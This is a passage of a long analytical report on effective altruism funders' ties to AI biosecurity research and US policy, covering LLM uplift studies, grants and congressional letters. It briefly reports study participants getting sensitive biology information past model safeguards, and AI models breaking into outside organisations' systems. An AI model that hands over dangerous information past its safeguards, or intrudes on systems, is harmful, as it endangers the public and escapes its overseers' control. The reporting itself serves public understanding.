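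*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 57 novices could solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with chatbots beat them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

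Chatbots working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, which suggests that people had not learned to use them well. The gap between novices with AI and those without it could therefore grow even if the models stopped improving. But only ten people did most of the written tasks, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, found much less benefit from AI. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave a randomly chosen half access to the leading chatbots with the safety filters off. The participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the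 three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This was a null result with some signs of an effect. People with AI got further through almost every stage, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial's planners had expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

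The table sets these results beside each study's connection to Open Philanthropy.

| Study | What people did | Internet-only group? | Result | Connection to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | One-hour class exercise | No | Alarming | Two authors at SecureBio |
| Gopal and colleagues | Hackathon | No | Alarming about future models | Several authors at SecureBio |
| RAND | Wrote attack plans | Yes | No significant difference | Major grantee; no gift traced to the study |
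| OpenAI | Answered questions | Yes | Small, not significant | Received a grant in 2017 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems on a computer | Yes | About four times as accurate with AI | Several authors at SecureBio |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | Yes | No significant difference in completion | Not a named funder; SecureBio and RAND staff helped |

The table does not show a clear pattern of grantees finding more danger than other researchers. RAND found no measurable effect, and SecureBio staff helped with a laboratory trial that found less danger than pessimists had expected. The type of test predicts the results better than the funding does. The two exercises without a comparison group raised alarm, the recent problem-solving study found a large effect, and the laboratory trial found a small one at most. Still, six studies are too few to settle the matter, and researchers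 who already believe in a danger may prefer the tests most likely to reveal it.

The laboratory trial also had funders with a stake in its results. Hong and colleagues thanked the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design but did not control it. Anyone who distrusts SecureBio's alarming results because of Open Philanthropy has as much reason to be wary of a reassuring result that AI companies helped to pay for. Readers can learn more from each study's design than from its funding, and Hong and colleagues had registered their design in advance.

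### Why the novices failed

Researchers then disagreed about what the laboratory trial meant. A common explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues more generally that threat assessments give too much weight to written knowledge and too little to such skills and to the work of combining all the stages of a weapons programme.

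SecureBio's staff have argued the opposite. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) wrote that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so the inexperience of would-be attackers is a poor defence. The following month, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the chatbots. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, so the participants' poor laboratory skills were only part of the problem. Newer models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

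If that is right, the trial mostly measured the faults of models that are now out of date. The finding also suits SecureBio, which had been warning of the danger since 2023 and might not have searched as hard for flaws in an alarming result. But Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, had already noticed that the models frequently gave incorrect answers in one of the tasks. The analysis shows that the advice has improved, but another laboratory trial would be needed to show whether beginners can now act on it.

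### How AI companies rate their own models

AI companies have become more worried about their own products. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the decision, and that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. OpenAI adopted its comparable "High" rating for biology that July, also as a precaution.

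Transformer's February 2026 overview, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4 but wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

These ratings are decisions made under uncertainty and are weaker evidence than a trial. A company may like to advertise how powerful its model is, but strict safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate biologists. The ratings are also not independent of the people Open Philanthropy funded. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 included one that SecureBio had designed, on getting around DNA screening, which no model could reliably complete, according to Transformer.

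### Was the warning right?

The evidence from 2023 was too weak to justify how heavily policy writers relied on it. By the end of that year, even some of the researchers had agreed that their work did not show a present danger. Later results cannot make that evidence stronger, because a forecast can come true for reasons that the original experiment did not test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators in July 2023 that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but only unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years, which meant between mid-2025 and mid-2026. By mid-2025, chatbots could already outperform most experts on written problems, as he had feared, but they did not yet enable many beginners to succeed in a laboratory. By mid-2026, models had improved and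 companies were more worried, but the published trials described here all used models from 2025 or earlier.

The absence of an attack does not settle the question either. Steph Batalis of CSET, another grantee, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to know easily whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. She added that people with the skills rarely want to use them for an attack.

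Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people using AI than about beginners, though most of the trials had studied beginners. Anthropic gave examples of skilled use in September 2026, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that the company considered worrying enough to block. The 2023 classroom exercise had excluded anyone with that kind of training.

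## How did the fellowship, the think tanks and the funder answer?

Horizon, RAND and Open Philanthropy answered separately, mostly in short statements to reporters. Much of what they said was accurate, but they tended to deny that the funder gave orders rather than address the harder question of whether it had influenced which experts officials would hear from.

### Independence from the funder

Remco Zwetsloot gave the fullest reply, about seven weeks after Politico's first article. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. Horizon took no policy positions, he said, and pressed none on its fellows, who agreed on their work with their host offices. He said its written fundraising policy was to refuse money from anyone who seemed to want the fellowship to bring about specific policy outcomes.

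The coverage contains no instruction from the foundation that would contradict Zwetsloot. Horizon's policy permits a lot, though, because it concerns only specific outcomes. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes broader aims. The foundation wanted to find and support capable people who were passionate about making transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) turn out well. It also wanted governments to get better-informed advice about such AI, and cited its grants to CSET as an example. A donor can pursue both aims without caring whether a particular bill passes, so Horizon could take the foundation's money and still follow its policy. Zwetsloot did not give an example of a donor Horizon had turned away.

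Horizon itself chose the fellows, and the people who first ran it were close to the funder. Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces the institute's tax filing for 2022, lists three board members: Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. The filing counts one of them as independent, almost certainly Toner, because the tax authorities' test is mainly whether the organisation pays the board member, and Horizon paid the other two. The board later became more varied and included Michael Kratsios, who had served in the first Trump administration.

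### Horizon's donors

Zwetsloot said the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to become one of several funders. The tax records show how far that had happened by the end of 2024.

| Year | Horizon's income | Horizon's spending | Sources that the records identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $0.22 million | Good Ventures, $11.84 million; Open Philanthropy Action Fund, $0.10 million |
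| 2023 | $4.35 million | $4.21 million | Small gifts of $0.14 million; investment income of $0.42 million |
| 2024 | $13.09 million | $5.24 million | $11.23 million through three managers of donors' accounts; $0.32 million from four other organisations |

Horizon's income for 2022 equals, to the dollar, the large Good Ventures gift plus the one from the Action Fund, so Horizon must have booked both that year, although Grantable dates the Good Ventures gift to 2023. All of Horizon's money in its first year as a separate organisation therefore came from Open Philanthropy and its main donors. That year's income was more than Horizon spent in total up to the end of 2024, about $9.7 million, so it could still have been funding a fellow who started in 2024, even if others had given since.

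The records for 2023 are less clear. Grantable lists $6.5 million under 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for wealthy donors. But Horizon's income that year could not have included that amount, and Cause IQ puts Horizon's total contributions received in 2023 at only $3.9 million.

By 2024 Horizon looked much less dependent. The records list no gift from Good Ventures that year, and Horizon ended it with $20 million in assets, enough for almost four years at its current rate of spending, so it could have afforded to lose or refuse a donor. However, about 86% of its 2024 income came through the National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. The unnamed donors may have no connection to Open Philanthropy, or they may be among the other philanthropists it advises.

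### The fellows' views

In 2025 Horizon told the Washington Examiner, "Our fellows span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors." It also said it did not screen applicants for ideological alignment.

The placements support this as far as political parties go. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, so Horizon was not just sending people to the movement's natural political allies.

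But critics objected to the belief that AI might cause a catastrophe, which people in both parties hold. People can also want the same policy for different reasons. Many conservatives support limits on selling advanced chips to China because they fear its army, and many effective altruists support them because they worry about how China would develop AI. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her as "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer.

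There is better evidence that the fellows disagree about AI itself. Some have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome regulation. A person close to the institute, whom the Examiner did not name, had socialised with fellows and found some sceptical of effective altruism. Zwetsloot's examples of their work included auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of present-day problem that critics accused the network of neglecting. The evidence does not show how common such views are among the fellows. Horizon had placed more than 50 by the time Founders Pledge recommended it to donors, and a handful of sceptics would make the claim of varied views true.

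Recruitment also affects the mix of fellows, even if Horizon never asks applicants what they believe. The effective altruism movement's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading of global catastrophic risks, and people who find the programme there probably already worry about those risks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) instead presents it to students as a way into federal technology jobs. According to the same notice, over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time work in policy and government, so who is selected matters long after the one-year placement ends.

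### Advising as a think tank's job

Sella Nevo of RAND told VentureBeat that Politico had implied something improper, even though RAND had been giving policymakers research and analysis for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, had made the same point in the statement that DailyAI quoted.

They were right that a think tank may send its proposals to the White House, and officials would be worse informed if none did. But neither Nevo nor Hiday explained whether a federal contract, a donor's gift or RAND's own funds had paid for the staff's time on Executive Order 14110. RAND usually works for a government client that has commissioned the research and knows what it cost. If a gift paid for the staff's time, the White House was getting free help from people whose work a private foundation supported, which differs from RAND's usual arrangement even if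 it is legal.

Nevo denied any direct part in the order, but only for himself and his Meselson Center at RAND. In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Jason Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. Neither statement contradicts Ted Cruz's account, which pointed to Jeff Alstott and other staff, or RAND's admission that it had made recommendations.

"No role" is still a generous description of Matheny's position. He ran the organisation and had told his own staff that its analyses informed the order, though he may well have written none of it. The Fox statement alone would give readers a poor idea of how closely his institution had been involved.

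Nevo also conceded a possible indirect influence, which is more interesting for the biosecurity part of the story. He did not describe how his centre's work, such as that on DNA synthesis screening, might have reached the people drafting the order. The centre did not yet have a public website, although he hoped it would soon, so an outsider in December 2023 would have struggled to find out what it had produced or who supported it.

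### Knowing the movement

Nevo also argued that anyone with long experience in AI security was likely to have met effective altruists, and there is a good deal of truth in this. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought AI could do enormous good or harm. In a field that small, two experts may both know effective altruists without having coordinated anything.

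The argument is weaker for biology, where Johns Hopkins and the federal laboratories had plenty of experts before effective altruism existed. An official who wanted advice on pathogens could have found someone with no connection to the movement, though perhaps not someone who also understood language models.

It also explains familiarity with effective altruism better than enthusiasm for it. Nevo's networking profile suggests he was a willing participant, though this need not have affected his research. He was at least fairly open about it, since a reporter could find the profile with a search. Anthropic's leaders have taken a different approach. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. Readers can make allowances for an affiliation more easily when an expert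 explains it than when the expert denies it and others report it.

VentureBeat, DailyAI and the Examiner quote no official reply from CSET, Johns Hopkins or SecureBio, and don't mention contacting them. They reported mostly on RAND, Horizon and the White House. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, answered for himself, and the SecureBio researchers who defended their experiments online were not speaking for the organisation.

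### Who could profit?

Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued that rules on the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic. This was the closest any of the people named came to saying outright that nobody stood to profit. Anthropic described the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who then included Matheny, as "financially disinterested".

Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires the foundation's own employees who investigate grants to list relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The foundation's lawyers then decide how to handle each serious conflict. They may tell the employee to inform whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the employee off the grant. Staff may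 not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and they may not give anything of value to a government official unless the foundation has cleared it as lawful.

These are sensible precautions against employees steering money to friends, which was a real possibility in such a close community. But the critics were concerned about a different conflict. The summary covers team members' private interests and does not mention donors' investments or the advice grantees give. An employee could have followed every rule in it when recommending a grant to RAND, and Moskovitz would still have owned part of a company that RAND's proposals affected.

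Holden Karnofsky's career shows how hard it is to separate the foundation from the industry. He co-founded the foundation, was already married to Anthropic's president, and had joined Anthropic by February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It is unsurprising if outsiders saw a conflict of interest, though these ties are not evidence that he expected to gain from the 2023 grants.

Besides issuing a statement, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025, the Washington Examiner reported, so he could no longer profit personally from the shares. He still owned them in 2023, so the transfer came too late to affect that year's advice. The charity now has a financial interest in Anthropic instead, since it will have more to give away if the company's value rises.

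The foundation also has its own investments. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the renamed funder had promised the charity future equity from those holdings, so at least some of the proceeds should buy mosquito nets rather than enrich anyone. But a foundation whose budget depends on the success of AI companies may find it harder to support rules that would seriously hurt them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next large wave of money for the field to AI companies' stock market listings.

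Alstott's proposals on gene synthesis would have earned Anthropic nothing, which is a point in the foundation's favour. But if Coefficient Giving's biosecurity investments include shares in companies that sell DNA screening or detect new pathogens, laws requiring those services could raise the value of its holdings. That would be a concern for its future grants, but it is little evidence of what anyone intended in 2023.

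### The new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said the new name reflected its growing work with donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. A coefficient multiplies a number, and the organisation hoped to multiply those donors' giving. The couple remain central. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces the organisation's latest large commitment to global health, in partnership with their foundation, Good Ventures.

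After the organisation changed its name, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) still identified it as the former Open Philanthropy and as linked to effective altruism. The organisation announced the change publicly, so there is no good reason to think it was trying to hide, but the renaming didn't answer any of the criticisms.

The same month, the foundation responded to David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who accused it of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against the technology. Fortune (2025) quotes the foundation as saying that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. This was much the same answer as Horizon gave about its fellows, since work can favour neither party and still come overwhelmingly from people who share one view of AI.

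### What changed in practice

Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, and Moskovitz transferred his shares. The stated reason for both moves was to avoid a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Horizon found new sources of money, though Zwetsloot had planned to do so anyway. The gifts to RAND continued on the same terms.

Effective altruists also argued among themselves about how open they had been. On the movement's message board, one reader of Politico's first article suggested that people working on catastrophic risks should cooperate more visibly with those studying the harms of current systems. Another complained that members downvoted awkward questions about AI safety, which would put off journalists who came to the forum to learn. A third wondered whether search engine optimisation might improve the movement's publicity. In a separate discussion, a member warned that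 if the movement's allies held billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, its organisations might go easy on the company or tilt their policy proposals in its favour. Outside critics had been raising similar concerns since 2023.

RAND did not say which of its suggestions the White House had adopted. The Examiner sought comment from Matheny in April 2026 but printed none. Horizon did not say in its statements whose money funded the donor accounts. None of the three organisations promised that the experts it paid or funded would tell officials where the money came from before advising them. Such a promise would have been easy to make and would have met the complaint about disclosure without requiring anyone to give up a grant.

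## What did members of Congress do with the charges?

Members of Congress took up the charges mainly by writing letters. The first, in December 2023, was about the quality of AI safety research. Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 letters were about money and influence. By 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name while arguing against AI regulation.

### The House science committee's letter

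On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, a federal agency, was setting up the AI Safety Institute, which would write guidance on AI risks and pay outside groups for research. The signers were the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the subcommittee leaders Mike Collins, Jay Obernolte, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Foushee's office.

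The members told NIST that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and they did not want NIST to rush. They asked it to award money openly, to hold recipients to the same standards as other federally funded researchers, and to brief the committee on the institute's process and use of funds.

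In their letter, the members did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, and they mentioned RAND only in a footnote. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) quotes the passage, in which the members complained that organisations "hide behind secrecy", use tests that do not measure what they are meant to, or cite research that has not gone through "robust review processes, such as academic peer review". Their example was RAND's report on AI and biological attacks. They must have meant the interim report of October 2023, because the final report came out a month after the letter.

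RAND peer-reviews its research reports but manages the process itself, whereas a journal's editor is usually independent of the researchers' employer. The report had therefore probably received some review, though not the kind the members gave as their model. The missing comparison with people who used only the web would have been a stronger complaint, and SecureBio's classroom exercise would have been an even better example.

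DailyAI read the letter as a warning about RAND and its effective-altruist funding. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* mentioned neither RAND nor that funding. Neither outlet printed a reply from RAND. The dates also count against DailyAI's reading. Politico published its article on RAND and the executive order just after the members sent their letter, so that article did not prompt their concern. They may have read the October article on Horizon's fellows, which listed their own committee among the hosts. If a fellow was still working there in December, that did not stop the committee's leaders from criticising one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees.

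DailyAI predicted tighter regulation if RAND was one of two groups that the institute had reportedly engaged, but did not establish that it was. No award to RAND is publicly known. In 2024 NIST announced $6 million for an AI research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2025 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Signature Science, a Texas company, to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. The company said the work was worth up to $3 million (Signature Science, 2025). The Trump administration was thus still paying for research on AI biorisk, through a contractor with expertise in biological and chemical threats.

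The signers were not trying to close the institute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* notes that Obernolte later joined other representatives in trying to establish and fund it through a spending bill.

### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He announced the letters in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The committee presented the payments as fact in the headline, but wrote in the line below only that companies "may be exploiting" the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to shape policy.

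Executive Order 14110 had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In April the White House said they had finished everything due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI work. In the letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz asked who had done the rest of the work and suggested that it was staff borrowed under the Act. He acknowledged that permanent employees could also have done it, and two of his four questions were about that possibility.

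He asked the foundation to list all its staff on loan, with their titles, offices and duties, and to supply copies of their agreements by 15 July. He also asked how much of their time the foundation's employees spent on AI. The agreements would have been the most useful because they would have shown who was paying the loaned staff.

Cruz relied on press reports for the claim that outside money was shaping policy. He cited Politico's October 2023 article on the Horizon fellows, its 2022 articles on Eric Schmidt, and a March 2024 New York Post article. He took from the Post the claim that Dustin Moskovitz was "paying the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. But Horizon chose and paid the fellows, so "his fellows" suggests a closer relationship than the evidence supports.

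Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from inside the administration. His examples do not show this. Neither Schmidt nor Moskovitz was running one of those companies in 2024, and Cruz cited no payment by a company to a borrowed official. He had better evidence in two officials who had worked in the industry: Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, a National Security Council staff member who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. But he wrongly called Christiano the head of the AI Safety Institute. Christiano led its safety work, and Elizabeth Kelly was the director.

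Another of Cruz's sources undercuts his complaint about the power of large technology companies. He wrote that "numerous groups" had warned that the order would keep new competitors out of the market, and he quoted a Reuters report. The quoted words came from NetChoice, a trade association that lobbies for members including Amazon, Google and Meta.

Axios, which broke the story in *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*, wrote that a Republican victory in the Senate that November could lead to a lengthy investigation. The Republicans won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the officials who had run AI policy left with the Biden administration. The committee's published letter and announcement include no answers from the agencies. According to the letter, the National Science Foundation had not replied to an earlier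 approach from Cruz's staff.

### The letter to RAND

In his 13 September 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published, Cruz accused RAND of playing an "outsized role" in drafting the order and having ties to companies that would benefit from it. He also accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media.

For the first, Cruz relied mostly on Politico's articles of December 2023 and February 2024. Besides overstating how closely the order matched Jeff Alstott's testimony, he got smaller details wrong or stretched them. He wrote that Jason Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help with the order, but the Washington Examiner reports that Matheny was speaking at an internal meeting. Cruz also put Matheny on Horizon's board. The Examiner reports that Matheny used to sit on its advisory board, and Horizon's 2022 tax filing lists three other people as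 directors.

The alleged financial tie between RAND and two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, depended on Cruz's description of Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Cruz had the flow of money backwards. The foundation's relationship with RAND is also older than either company. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes a grant awarded in July 2014 for research on the state's options for legalising marijuana, while OpenAI began in late 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Cruz could still have asked about a conflict of interest, because the foundation's main donor owned part of Anthropic.

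Cruz supported the censorship accusation by citing two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, and RAND papers on virtual worlds and generative AI. Taxpayers funded those contracts, so they are not evidence about effective altruism or its donors. Cruz still tied them to the order by calling section 4 a "plan to control speech". The section's provisions most related to speech concerned labelling and detecting AI-generated content. His summary of the section left out biological weapons and DNA screening.

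Cruz gave RAND until 27 September to explain its role in detail. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order before its publication, and of everyone there who had been paid by another organisation since January 2021. He also asked for a list of federal grants and contracts on misinformation or AI, and invited anyone with inside knowledge to contact his office. Full answers would have explained much of what is still unknown about the order's drafting. But Cruz led the committee's minority and could not compel a reply on his own, and the published letter does not include one.

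### The letter to the Justice Department

In November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign principals, such as governments or organisations, to register with the Justice Department. Cruz's main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British group whose paper on dangerous models had led 1a3orn to check the evidence on biological weapons.

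The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes the letter at length. Cruz wrote that the Centre's staff had lobbied in Washington, spoken at a Senate forum and commented on federal proposals. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited the Centre several times. The Centre was also about to hold an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

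These were real attempts to influence American policy, and they were more open than anything reporters had found the Horizon fellows doing. But Cruz's legal argument was incomplete. The Act requires the agent to register, but Cruz called the Centre the principal. He needed to identify an agent and show who directed it, for instance that the Centre's small American branch took instructions from Britain, or that the British government directed the Centre's work. A research collaboration with a government institute does not establish such control.

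The passages the committee released do not mention Open Philanthropy, one of the Centre's funders. Open Philanthropy is American, so its funding would not have supported a complaint about foreign control. Cruz instead accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. A year earlier, critics had accused the same network of caring too little about such problems.

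| Letter | Main allegation | Main evidence | Request | Mention of EA or Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House science leaders to NIST, December 2023 | Weak AI safety research might get federal money | The state of the field, with RAND's report as an example | Open awards and a briefing | Neither |
| Cruz to four agencies, July 2024 | Donors and companies were shaping policy through borrowed staff | Politico and the New York Post | Staff lists and agreements | EA |
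| Cruz to RAND, September 2024 | RAND shaped the order to suit AI companies and aided censorship | Politico, testimony and federal contracts | Names, contracts and an account of RAND's role | Both |
| Cruz to the Justice Department, November 2024 | A British group was lobbying without registering | The group's events, comments and staff | An investigation | Neither, in the published extracts |

### How the charge changed hands

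In 2023 the charge came largely from researchers such as Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worried that talk of catastrophe would serve the leading companies and draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, had similar priorities and cited the House letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* in February 2024. The institute wanted NIST to develop "rights-protecting" safety methods backed by better evidence.

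By then conservatives were campaigning against the executive order. Politico covered the campaign in January 2024, and Cruz later cited it. Cruz used the earlier critics' facts and much of their reasoning, pointing to a rich donor with a stake in the industry, staff placed inside government and rules that might protect established companies. A footnote in his letter to RAND cites *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, an essay from the website Tech Policy Press.

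But Cruz rejected the concern that had led many of the first critics to speak up, which was that officials spent too much time on hypothetical disasters and too little on problems such as biased algorithms. In his July letter, he called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" that officials used to justify policing AI.

The two camps could therefore agree about the donors while wanting opposite policies. Knowing who paid for Horizon's fellows does not help anyone choose between Raji's argument, which supports writing rules that bind the largest companies now, and Cruz's, which supports having far fewer rules.

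The left continued to raise the subject after Republicans took it up. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an October New Republic article, that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

### Republicans divide

Not all Republicans in Congress adopted Cruz's view. While Senator Jim Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, according to the Washington Examiner. Senators later added Banks's bill on chip sales to their version of the annual defence bill. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to give a larger role to the AI Safety Institute, which Cruz had linked to "woke" standards the year before. They argued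 that the United States needed to understand and prepare for China's progress in AI.

The White House was more hostile. David Sacks had already accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money". Other officials joined in during September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower AI development. Both companies had reported that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Trump called the idea that AI threatened humanity a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Scribner reported, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

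In 2023, reporters had asked whether particular experts had undisclosed ties to a funder. The officials instead attacked a set of beliefs, and in the statements Scribner quotes they did not identify a grant, a fellow or a piece of advice. Nolan and Forlini saw the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. They cite a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The propaganda Sacks alleged could explain their fear, but so could the companies' own reports of break-ins.

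House Republicans were meanwhile questioning the companies' motives. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Troy Downing of Montana, who pointed out that executives worried about doom could stop the work "in their own shops". Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted big businesses that wanted "big government to suppress competition". Knott's argument resembled Raji's about licensing, but it was about the companies and did not rely on claims about foundations or fellowships.

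Obernolte, who had signed the House letter in 2023, wanted Congress to act soon and feared a "Chernobyl moment". Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, promoted a bill that would have NIST set standards for identifying AI agents on a network, monitoring them and cutting off their access.

The following month Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a complaint that is hard to reconcile with Cruz's. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Cruz had argued that AI companies would profit from the regulation that such fears encouraged, whereas Moreno thought the warnings were at odds with Anthropic's sales pitch. Moreno also wanted Amodei to talk more about national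 security.

Cruz's concern about foreign influence reappeared in a new form in a July 2026 letter to the Justice Department, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026). The letter pointed to Chinese and Russian state media that opposed both new American data centres and limits on chip exports. Many effective altruists support those limits, so they disagree with those outlets on chip exports.

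## Did the charges damage the experts' standing as neutral advisers?

The charges probably did some damage, though less than critics hoped or the experts feared. The experts kept most of their funding and their access to officials after 2023, and Washington did not reject the warning about AI and biological weapons when the administration that first acted on it left office. It is harder to tell whether officials came to trust the experts' advice less, because no public survey appears to have covered officials' views of effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or the groups it funded.

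### What surveys can tell

The Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff for Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Of those surveyed, 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. The survey was about where officials get information, so it offers little evidence of whether they discount an expert because of a donor.

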